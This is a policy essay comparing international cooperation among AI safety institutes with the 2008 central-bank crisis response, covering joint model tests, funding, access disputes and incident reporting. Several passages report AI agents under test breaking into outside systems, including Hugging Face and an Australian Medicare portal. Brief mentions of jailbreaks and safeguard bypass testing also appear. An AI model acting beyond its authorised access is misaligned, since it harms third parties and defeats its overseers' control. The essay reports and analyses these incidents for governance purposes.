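The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. The institutes first cooperated in pairs, much as the Fed had arranged its swap lines one central bank at a time. In April 2024 the US and the UK signed a memorandum on close collaboration, and the US began a dialogue with the EU's AI Office about developing tests together.

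Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the wider network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, set no specific goals and created no mechanism for reaching them. According to CSIS, the statement suggested that cooperation "may include" coordinated research, shared resources and information, common best practices, and tests that members exchange or develop together.

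The members' experts first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The Financial Stability Forum had taken about as long to hold its first meeting. Before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS urged the members to settle their goals, deadlines and leadership. It also warned that few officials in these countries had real expertise in AI governance, and that the G7, the United Nations and several other bodies were already competing for their time.

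The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but are not members; the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would fill the final place. India, which was planning its own institute by October 2024, is not a member either.

China's absence from the network matters most. Iyer briefly mentions that China has a separate AI safety network. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, described panic in Washington over Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the best American ones but was a sign that China might be catching up. The newsletter also argued that Chinese developers have much worse safety practices and tend to release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has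 the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

The Network has no Chinese member, and the Financial Stability Forum didn't include China until March 2009. China's absence from the Forum didn't slow the swap lines, because only the Fed could create dollars. But if a Chinese company developed a dangerous AI model, the Network would have no Chinese member to ask about it.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also stressed that public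 trust would help people adopt AI.

The US institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, and the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The Network's new name may be partly political, but it also describes the members' joint work more accurately than the old one did.

### Three joint tests

By the time of the San Diego meeting, the institutes had run three joint tests, mainly to work out how to test models. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had released. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given text. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results.

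Singapore's institute led the second exercise in early 2025. Participants tested two more models with public weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether the models would help with crimes, expose private information or infringe copyright, and whether users could bypass their safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also used language models to grade the answers, and these grades did not always match those of human reviewers.

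The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and were less interested in comparing models.

These exercises gave officials practice in working together, which central bankers also had before 2008. But the exercises did not simulate an emergency. The institutes chose the models and subjects in advance, and nobody had to decide what to do about a bad result.

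### From principles to guidance

In February 2026 UK AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out eight principles that came from the San Diego discussions and the members' other work.

Testers should decide what a test is for before they design or run it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Depending on the purpose, they should measure either the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. They should make the conditions realistic and consider different languages and cultures. They should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading the model's transcripts, and estimate the uncertainty. Reports should describe each test separately, including how testers elicited the model's behaviour, and present the main findings in language non-specialists can understand.

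The advice about transcripts is especially useful for testing agents. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

The members left five questions open. By July, three members had each published a paper on one of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

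| Question left open in February 2026 | Member paper by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the model could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should testers put first when time and money are short? | France: decide which results would change a decision, and start with quick tests |
| What information should testers share? | Canada: share as much as possible, but withhold details that could help attackers |
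| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should testers examine a whole AI system and not just the model inside it? | Singapore: build realistic test environments, and look at how the system reaches a result as well as the result |

That month the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, meant for independent testers outside government and the AI companies. It covers how to choose a test for a given purpose, make results comparable, improve elicitation, keep records, and fix common technical faults. To compare two results, for instance, a reader needs to know what settings each tester used and what counted as a correct answer. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

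The guidance appeared about 20 months after the San Francisco meeting. The Basel Committee took roughly as long to write Basel III, whose capital requirements would cost banks money and divide governments. Members gave up little by agreeing to the Network's principles, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would handle a real conflict of interest. Several of the institutes were still recruiting staff during those 20 months, which may partly explain the pace.

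A harder commitment from 2024 seems to have made less progress. At the Seoul summit, governments and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. They were due to confirm these thresholds in Paris in February 2025. Neither of UK AISI's 2026 summaries mentions them. Without a shared threshold, two institutes could get the same score for a capability and still disagree about whether it is an emergency.

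### No published emergency procedure

The two summaries don't mention incident response either, including who would call whom if a model caused serious harm, how quickly the institutes would meet, or what each would do afterwards. The Network may have something like the contact lists and crisis simulations that the G20 asked of bank supervisors in 2008, but it describes neither in these summaries.

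It is also unclear how members should handle confidential findings. The Seoul Statement allowed them to share "relevant information". Canada's paper recommends withholding sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that advice is about what testers should publish. An institute could keep a dangerous finding from the public and still send it to its nine foreign counterparts, and neither summary explains whether it should.

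The institutes may have private arrangements, perhaps under the memorandum between the US and the UK. Central banks did not publish their telephone calls in October 2008, so the lack of a public procedure is weak evidence that the institutes have none. But without a public procedure, outsiders can't judge how well such an arrangement would work.

The Network doesn't appear to have a secretariat. As coordinator, the UK leads the work on best practices, and DSIT mentioned no separate staff or budget for the role.

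The financial network's speed depended more on what each member could do at home than on having a secretariat. The Fed and its partners opened the swap lines without one, while the Basel Committee had the BIS to support it and still took years over its capital rules. A secretariat might still save the institutes some time.

In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious AI security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They presumably did not think the Network already performed these functions.

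### Who can demand access to a model

The EU AI Office is the only member with regulatory powers, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG. Most of the budget figures below are also from 2024.

| Member | Funding | Regulatory powers |
|---|---|---|
| UK | More than £100 million at the start, with annual funding to stay at its 2024–25 level until 2030 | None |
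| US | $10 million a year | None |
| EU | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office | Enforces the AI Act |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
| Singapore | S$50 million in 2022 for the research center that became its institute | None |

These amounts are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods and, in some cases, different kinds of work. CFG listed the funding of the French and Japanese institutes as unclear. The gap between the UK and the US is more certain. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US center still received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which would put the British budget at around $80 million. But the US government can draw on more than the center's budget, since NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, also runs a testing taskforce with experts from more than ten federal agencies.

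The UK also recruited faster, as CFG measured it by experience and senior appointments. Within 81 days, the British institute, then still a taskforce, had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. The US institute took 74 days to hire Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. After more than 104 days, the EU AI Office had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its safety unit.

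The think tank CFG concluded that the EU might do better to leave safety research to another body, and that an office that enforces the law could find it harder to win companies' trust. A company might well speak more freely to researchers than to an office that can penalize it. Some companies told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because of the quality of its work.

Voluntary cooperation lasts only as long as companies agree to it. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report, though she was defending her own institution's law. The Commission's right to test models is also of limited use without enough experts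 to do the testing.

The US center relies on agreements with companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The new agreements provided for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the center had by then renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

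The British institute's access to new AI models can depend on a foreign government as well as on the companies. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration dropped the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Much of this account comes from a report in the *Telegraph*. When Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeated the report on 11 October, Trump's spokespeople and the two companies had not yet commented.

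If the report is right, one member's government cut off another member's access to the models it was supposed to test. The British institute depended on the American government for access to models much as the ECB had depended on the Fed for dollars, but the Fed had wanted to lend. The American government evidently saw less benefit in letting the UK test American models, though it later changed its mind.

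### Changes at the US center

The US launched the Network, but its own institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

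Collin Burns became the center's director in April 2026 but lost the job within days. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had realized that he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July after three months.

A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director while he looked for a permanent one. He still held both jobs in November.

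This turnover makes it harder to form the kind of personal ties that Sahasrabuddhe found among central bankers. The British institute also had only an interim director when the UK became coordinator in December 2025. Technical staff may know their foreign colleagues well even when directors change, but an urgent decision would probably need someone more senior.

It has also become less clear who directs the center's work. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials described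 a looser arrangement, telling the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the change think it could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Staff who work close to the president may get decisions sooner, but foreign institutes could have more reason to doubt what those staff tell them.

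The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why, and OpenAI has called for more money and support for the center. Foreign institutes may still get the results privately, but outside researchers can no longer check them.

Congress has not given the center a firm legal basis. AI companies asked Congress to do so in 2024, and in July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was still calling for a law to make the center a permanent part of NIST. The Fed's swap lines also had a weak legal basis, but Congress had established the Fed itself by statute in 1913.

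## How both networks responded to AI events in 2026

In early April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks depend on that software, so bank supervisors had reason to worry. That spring and summer, AI agents being tested also broke into the systems of outside organizations.

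Both events concerned the FSB's members as well as the Network's, which makes it possible to compare the two by date.

### The spring meetings in Washington

The world's finance ministers and central bankers were already due in Washington that month for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, government debt and lending by private funds, but Mythos Preview dominated the conversation, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

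The US had responded first. A week earlier, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had called in the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks and Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, to discuss the weaknesses the model had revealed. JPMorgan was one of about 40 companies to which Anthropic had given Mythos Preview so they could repair their own systems, and other large American banks said they were also testing it.

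Most European supervisors had not been able to try it. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, described his agency's response as "a process that is starting". An executive at a big bank in Europe said it was too early to know how serious the threat was, and that his bank was still asking Anthropic for access.

The FSB's representatives discussed the model on Wednesday 15 April. Claims Journal reported that Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, who heads the FSB's main risk-monitoring committee, promised to collect what members knew and share it among them. Regulators outside the US feared that their lack of access put their financial systems at a disadvantage. Macklem also said that there was no immediate attack or crisis.

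The FSB was therefore discussing the problem little more than a week after most policymakers had first noticed it, partly because the officials were in Washington anyway. Similarly, in October 2008, Mexico's central bank governor used the IMF's annual meetings to ask the Fed for a swap line.

Authorities can share only information that they have and are free to pass on. Bailey went directly to Anthropic for it. In a speech at Columbia University, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* dates to 15 April, he said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic planned to brief the FSB's members at his request. No public record was found of when the briefing took place or what the members learned from it.

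By then Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. At one point the administration restricted access to the model to US nationals (CNA's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, which gives no dates).

The US government had a better reason to hold back the model than the Fed would have had to hold back dollars in 2008. A dollar loan is repaid after a few weeks, but a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and each new user adds to the risk of a leak. The restriction put countries without access at a disadvantage. IMF officials warned in May that developing economies could be more exposed to AI-driven attacks because they have weaker defenses and less money to spend on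 them.

### Guidance, a letter and a deadline

| Date in 2026 | Step by a financial authority | Days since 15 April | What it asked of anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | FSB representatives discuss Mythos Preview | 0 | Members to share information |
| 10 June | FSB publishes draft practices for AI in finance | 56 | Voluntary; comments by 22 July |
| 31 August | Bailey's letter to the G20 | 138 | Governments to support safe release of models; banks to prepare |
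| 15 October | FSB publishes final practices | 183 | Voluntary |
| 31 October | ECB's deadline for banks' plans | 199 | Euro-area banks to present a plan |

The June document was not designed as a response to Mythos Preview, although it looks like a fairly quick one. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* reports that the FSB had not developed the practices for the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones, although several would help with those risks.

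Most of the 12 practices concern a bank's own use of AI. If a bank wants a model to decide who gets a loan, for example, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that its directors make somebody responsible for the system, check the data behind it, prefer a model whose decisions people can explain, and monitor its performance. Mythos Preview posed a different problem, because an attacker could use such a model against a bank that used no AI. The last two practices come closest to addressing this. One recommends including AI-related cyber scenarios in a bank's tests and exercises, and the other covers dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB called the practices a menu and said they were not an international standard.

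Bailey addressed frontier models directly in his letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The letter was dated 28 August, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), and the FSB published it three days later.

Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern because frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*, he argued that one incident could disrupt several banks at once, because banks in many countries rely on the same few technology companies. Countries also differ in their laws and ability to recover, so he thought a weak country could endanger the others. Many countries, he wrote, "do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies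 develop and release frontier models.

Bailey asked banks to prepare for an attack on several firms or on a shared supplier, and to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines (see also Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026). He asked governments to prioritise the safe release of models.

That second request was probably the more important one, but it went to finance ministers and central bankers, who don't usually regulate AI developers. They could pass it on to colleagues at home. In its press release, the FSB (2026) added only that it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

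The letter came 138 days after the FSB first discussed the model. The first swap lines of 2007 took about as long, 125 days, but they made $24 billion available, while the letter created no new duties or resources. The comparison is harsh on the FSB, though, because Macklem had described the AI threat in April as still developing, whereas money markets had already seized up in August 2007.

Authorities with direct responsibility for banks asked for more. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's large banks, wanted a plan from banks by the end of October for handling the new threats. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, issued a joint statement. Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance* reports that the three authorities told firms to get better at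 fixing flaws, overseeing suppliers and recovering from attacks.

The FCA then reviewed how a group of firms was coping. In early September it reported that AI was finding flaws faster than firms could respond, and that their main difficulty was organizational, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The FCA said its review created no new rules, but a bank has a stronger reason to listen to its own supervisor than to an international board in Basel.

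The FSB finalized its 12 voluntary practices 127 days after publishing the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* describes the main changes. Banks should now monitor agents more closely in riskier uses and decide in advance when an agent needs a person's approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries".

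Agents had done that over the summer, but those incidents may not have changed the text. The FSB gave other reasons for the changes, including comments on the draft and banks' growing interest in agents.

### What the AI safety institutes did about Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute also evaluated Mythos Preview, which most European bank supervisors had been unable to try. An independent evaluation would have been useful to them because a company briefing its regulators has an interest in how dangerous and capable its product appears. A bank supervisor also can't easily tell from a count of flaws whether a model could get through a well-run bank's defenses.

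British officials were unusually well placed to bring the two networks together, because Bailey chaired the FSB and Britain's institute coordinated the Network.

No public record was found of the institute sending its results to the Network's nine other members, or of several institutes testing Mythos Preview together. The institutes may have shared results privately, and would have had good reasons to keep them confidential. The members met in Seoul in July, about three months after Anthropic's announcement, but company leaders and campaign groups also attended, so it was a poor occasion for sharing confidential findings. According to UK AISI, the members demonstrated their testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. Its account doesn't mention Mythos Preview.

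The institutes had met on the margins of a machine learning conference, much as the finance officials had met around the IMF meetings, but the conference came three months later. The institutes were also there to finish guidance on running tests, and nothing in the account suggests that Mythos Preview changed that plan.

### Who learned of the agent incidents, and when

*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 1 September 2026) listed four organizations whose tests had led to unauthorized actions against other people's systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Three cases have the best-documented dates.

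| What was affected | When | Who learned of it, and when | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations, by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | The public, from Anthropic, on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | The public, from Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible | 5 and 9 days |

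The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure. It is unclear when Anthropic found out or when it told the three organizations, so the first interval may include months in which nobody knew.

The Hugging Face case moved fastest because the victim noticed the attack and announced it, four days before OpenAI worked out whose agents had carried it out. American politicians responded within days of OpenAI's part becoming public. According to Transformer, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a bill that week that they had been drafting since before the incident. It would make AI developers report critical safety incidents and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Chris Fall resigned from the American institute the same week.

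In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before the Australian government heard about the intrusion into its own system. By the 84th day after Lehman's failure, fourteen central banks had swap lines with the Fed, six central banks had cut interest rates together, and the G20's leaders had met in Washington. An intrusion into one portal is a much smaller event than the collapse of an investment bank. Lehman also failed in public, and central bankers could see the stress in money markets from prices every morning. No such price reveals an AI incident, so if the developer or the victim doesn't notice it, or notices and says nothing, no institute can start to respond.

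Australia is a member of the Network, but no public record was found of another member giving it the news sooner. No public record was found, either, of a joint test, statement or emergency meeting by members over any of the summer's incidents, including the one at the UK institute. The other nine members could have used that institute's first-hand experience of a test going wrong when designing their own tests, and it may well have told them about it informally.

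The FSB addressed the incidents publicly. Bailey sent his letter to the G20 about seven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and press reports linked the letter to the actions of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models.

### The channel between the US and China

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents, as well as a wider dialogue on AI. The announcement came 76 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. We found no public record of either government using the channel since.

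The two presidents reached an agreement that the Network couldn't have, since China is not a member. It resembles the contact lists that the G20 asked bank supervisors to draw up in November 2008. The agreement should save time if, say, a Chinese model attacks an American hospital and officials in Washington need to find out whether Beijing is behind it.

But such a channel connects governments, and in the summer's cases companies usually had the facts first. If the US government had been the one to wait 84 days for a report, it would have had nothing to tell China in the meantime. The channel could still be useful for asking the other side whether it knows anything.

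### Talking quickly and acting quickly

Officials can talk quickly without changing what anyone does. The FSB's members were discussing Mythos Preview within days, and members of Congress were discussing Hugging Face within a week. The steps that most directly changed what people could do in 2026 came from single organizations that didn't have to negotiate with a foreign government first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, and the White House then asked it not to give more companies access.

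In October 2008 the central banks cut rates separately, but their governors had agreed to do it at the same hour. In 2026 the US restricted access to a model that European supervisors wanted to examine, and the ECB and the British authorities set out their own expectations for banks. These measures may have been sensible, but they were not joint action.

Part of the delay was probably deliberate. Bailey said in April that regulators who set rules too early might miss the target and distort how the technology develops, while those who waited too long could lose control. Policymakers were also reluctant to hold back a technology that could make their countries richer. Christine Lagarde, by now the ECB's president, said more simply that everyone wanted a framework to work within, but she didn't think one existed. Some regulators doubted that governments could agree on a global response while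 the war in the Middle East was adding to tensions between them.

There is no evidence in the later record that the FSB has found a faster way to act on AI. Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, before its ministers met in Bangkok. Safe adoption of AI would stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to the FSB's summary, which Basar (2026) published in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. In November the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that AI agents and models with public weights had made cyberattacks a more serious threat to financial stability, according to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026).

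That month the FSB's members also discussed a review of how the FSB prepares for crises of any kind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that AI is among the FSB's priorities for 2027 and that the FSB will publish the full program early in the year.

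## What AI safety institutes would need in order to act as fast

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order forced it to switch off both models, two of the most advanced in the world, for every customer that night.

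A cabinet secretary gave that order, not an AI safety institute. So some of the powers that let central banks act quickly already exist for AI, but mostly outside the institutes and in one country.

### An order sent on a Friday evening

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationality, so it had to block everyone.

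Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but never one as broad as the Anthropic directive. Hoefer points out that the rules suit the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a file, better than remote use of a model that answers anyone's questions.

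Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It called the flaw narrow and objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The order ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the two sides spent that time negotiating without any established procedure.

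### What the institutes have and what they lack

The financial cases suggest that legal authority is close to necessary for acting fast. Most institutes have no such authority over developers, although the EU AI Office does. In the US, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, but Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* notes that companies take part voluntarily. US federal law also doesn't require companies to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

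A government could fill this gap with an ordinary law. Even Anthropic said after the June order that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. A national law has limited reach, though. Kenya could order a model off its own market but would struggle to make an American company fix it.

The institutes also lack a ready instrument like the swap contract. The nearest thing is a promise in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. Developers committed to building mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The commitment covers how a model could be stopped, but not who may request it or on what grounds. An institute and a developer could agree in advance on a graded list of requests, such as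 disabling one tool, limiting a feature to verified users, or withdrawing the model. The June order had no such gradations, which is partly why it cut off Americans too, although the concern was foreign access. Such an agreement would need only a contract or memorandum, not a treaty.

Delegation would require even less of governments. In 2024, CSIS described the Network as having no leader and working by consensus or by letting members opt in. If ten institutes have to agree on the wording of a warning, they may lose a day. Each government could instead authorize one official to warn foreign institutes and call a developer without asking a minister first. Warnings are easier to delegate than orders because they don't force anyone to act. In September 2008, the FOMC gave a small subcommittee much greater power than such an official would have, and set a date for that power to expire.

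Before sending one, that official would have to judge how serious a finding was. Central bankers shared an imperfect measure of stress, the LIBOR-OIS spread, but AI has nothing similar. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard that judgment can be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI recommends that reporting rules also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

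Two efforts to agree on a measure began that autumn. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on incident categories and what to report, then try exchanging reports securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) says he modelled the pilot on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The Paris declaration also supports aligning incident classifications. Governments can agree on a measure without a treaty, and it needn't be very precise. Central banks acted without agreeing on what had caused the crisis, and an institute mainly needs to know whether a finding is urgent enough to tell a minister immediately.

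A protected channel for confidential findings is harder to arrange. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), gives two reasons members may hold back: a developer may refuse to let an institute test its model if it expects the results to reach nine other governments, and findings about cyberattacks can involve national secrets. Adan and colleagues suggest secure protocols like those financial intelligence units use to exchange information when investigating money laundering.

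The Paris declaration calls rapid alert systems essential, but it promises only to explore whether a new mechanism between governments and companies would help. A short alert could avoid much of the problem by giving the model, the severity and the recommended precaution, but not the method of attack. Developers could consent to such alerts when they first give an institute access.

With enough money, institutes could hire trained staff faster than they could build trust between them. The American center has far less money than the British institute, whether its annual budget is $10 million or the $15 million that Delo reports. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says that experts able to test advanced models increasingly work for the companies that make them. It recommends scholarships in return for public service, and stable careers that don't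 serve as a route into the industry. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, favors staff exchanges between institutes. Any two governments could start an exchange next month, but it would take years to produce relationships like those in Basel.

The US government's cooperation is the hardest to replace. Delo cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from the UK. Adan and colleagues think companies share information with the American and British governments partly because they are based in those countries and feel pressure from their governments. The Network can't apply that pressure itself.

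The institutes would hardly need a treaty if the US were willing to cooperate, and a treaty would not help much otherwise. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, so they might cooperate with foreign institutes on their own, but the US government can stop them by sending a letter.

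In 2008 the Fed lent dollars abroad partly because a dollar shortage in Europe was disturbing American markets. The US would have a similar reason to help other countries if criminals abroad could use an American model to attack American hospitals. In June, however, the US treated foreigners' access to American models as the danger.

### Looking for something to lend

Through a swap line, a central bank borrowed currency it badly wanted, at little risk to the lender, and later returned it. Few things that AI safety institutes could share have all three features.

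Institutes give up the least when they share test results. If the British institute sends Japan a report, it still has the report. Adan and colleagues add that sharing would keep institutes informed about models they cannot test themselves. Developers could benefit too if members recognized each other's tests, because a company would not have to repeat the same evaluation in ten places. But a shared secret, unlike a 28-day loan, cannot be returned, and no collateral would cover the damage if it leaked. *Safer together* also warns institutes against relying too heavily on one another for critical work, because a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation.

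Experts lent to another institute eventually return, but their own institute has to do without them in the meantime. Britain offered to make its institute's expertise available at the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If the institute had 60 people who could test a model's hacking skills and lent 15 of them to Japan for two weeks, it would have 45 left at a time when British ministers might want all 60. The Fed faced no such trade-off when it lent dollars. Computing power is easier to lend than people because nobody has to travel, but it is also scarce, and it is little use to an institute that has nobody to run the tests or no access to the model.

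That access is probably the best counterpart to dollars, because many institutes want it and only the developer can supply it, if its government doesn't object. The US could agree in advance with a few trusted institutes that, after a serious warning, their testers would get access to the affected model for a fixed number of days. Like a swap line, this arrangement would be bilateral, temporary and ready before the emergency. It would also follow the advice of Adan and colleagues, who oppose sharing unreleased models across the whole Network because some members may have weaker security. It would still be riskier than a swap, because a tester could learn something that the developer can't take back when the access ends.

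Institutes could also coordinate their requests to a developer, which would resemble the joint rate cut more than a swap line. Each would ask for the same precaution at the same time, under its own authority. A developer might find one clear request easier to meet than ten different ones.

The comparison with central banks is weaker here because institutes would often be asking for restraint. In 2008 commercial banks wanted to borrow the dollars that central banks offered. A developer that withdraws a model loses income, and its customers may move to a competitor whose model has the same flaw. The country that hosts the developer also loses jobs and tax revenue, while the other nine lose only a service. A request for restraint is therefore more like Basel III, which imposed costs that each country had reason to delay.

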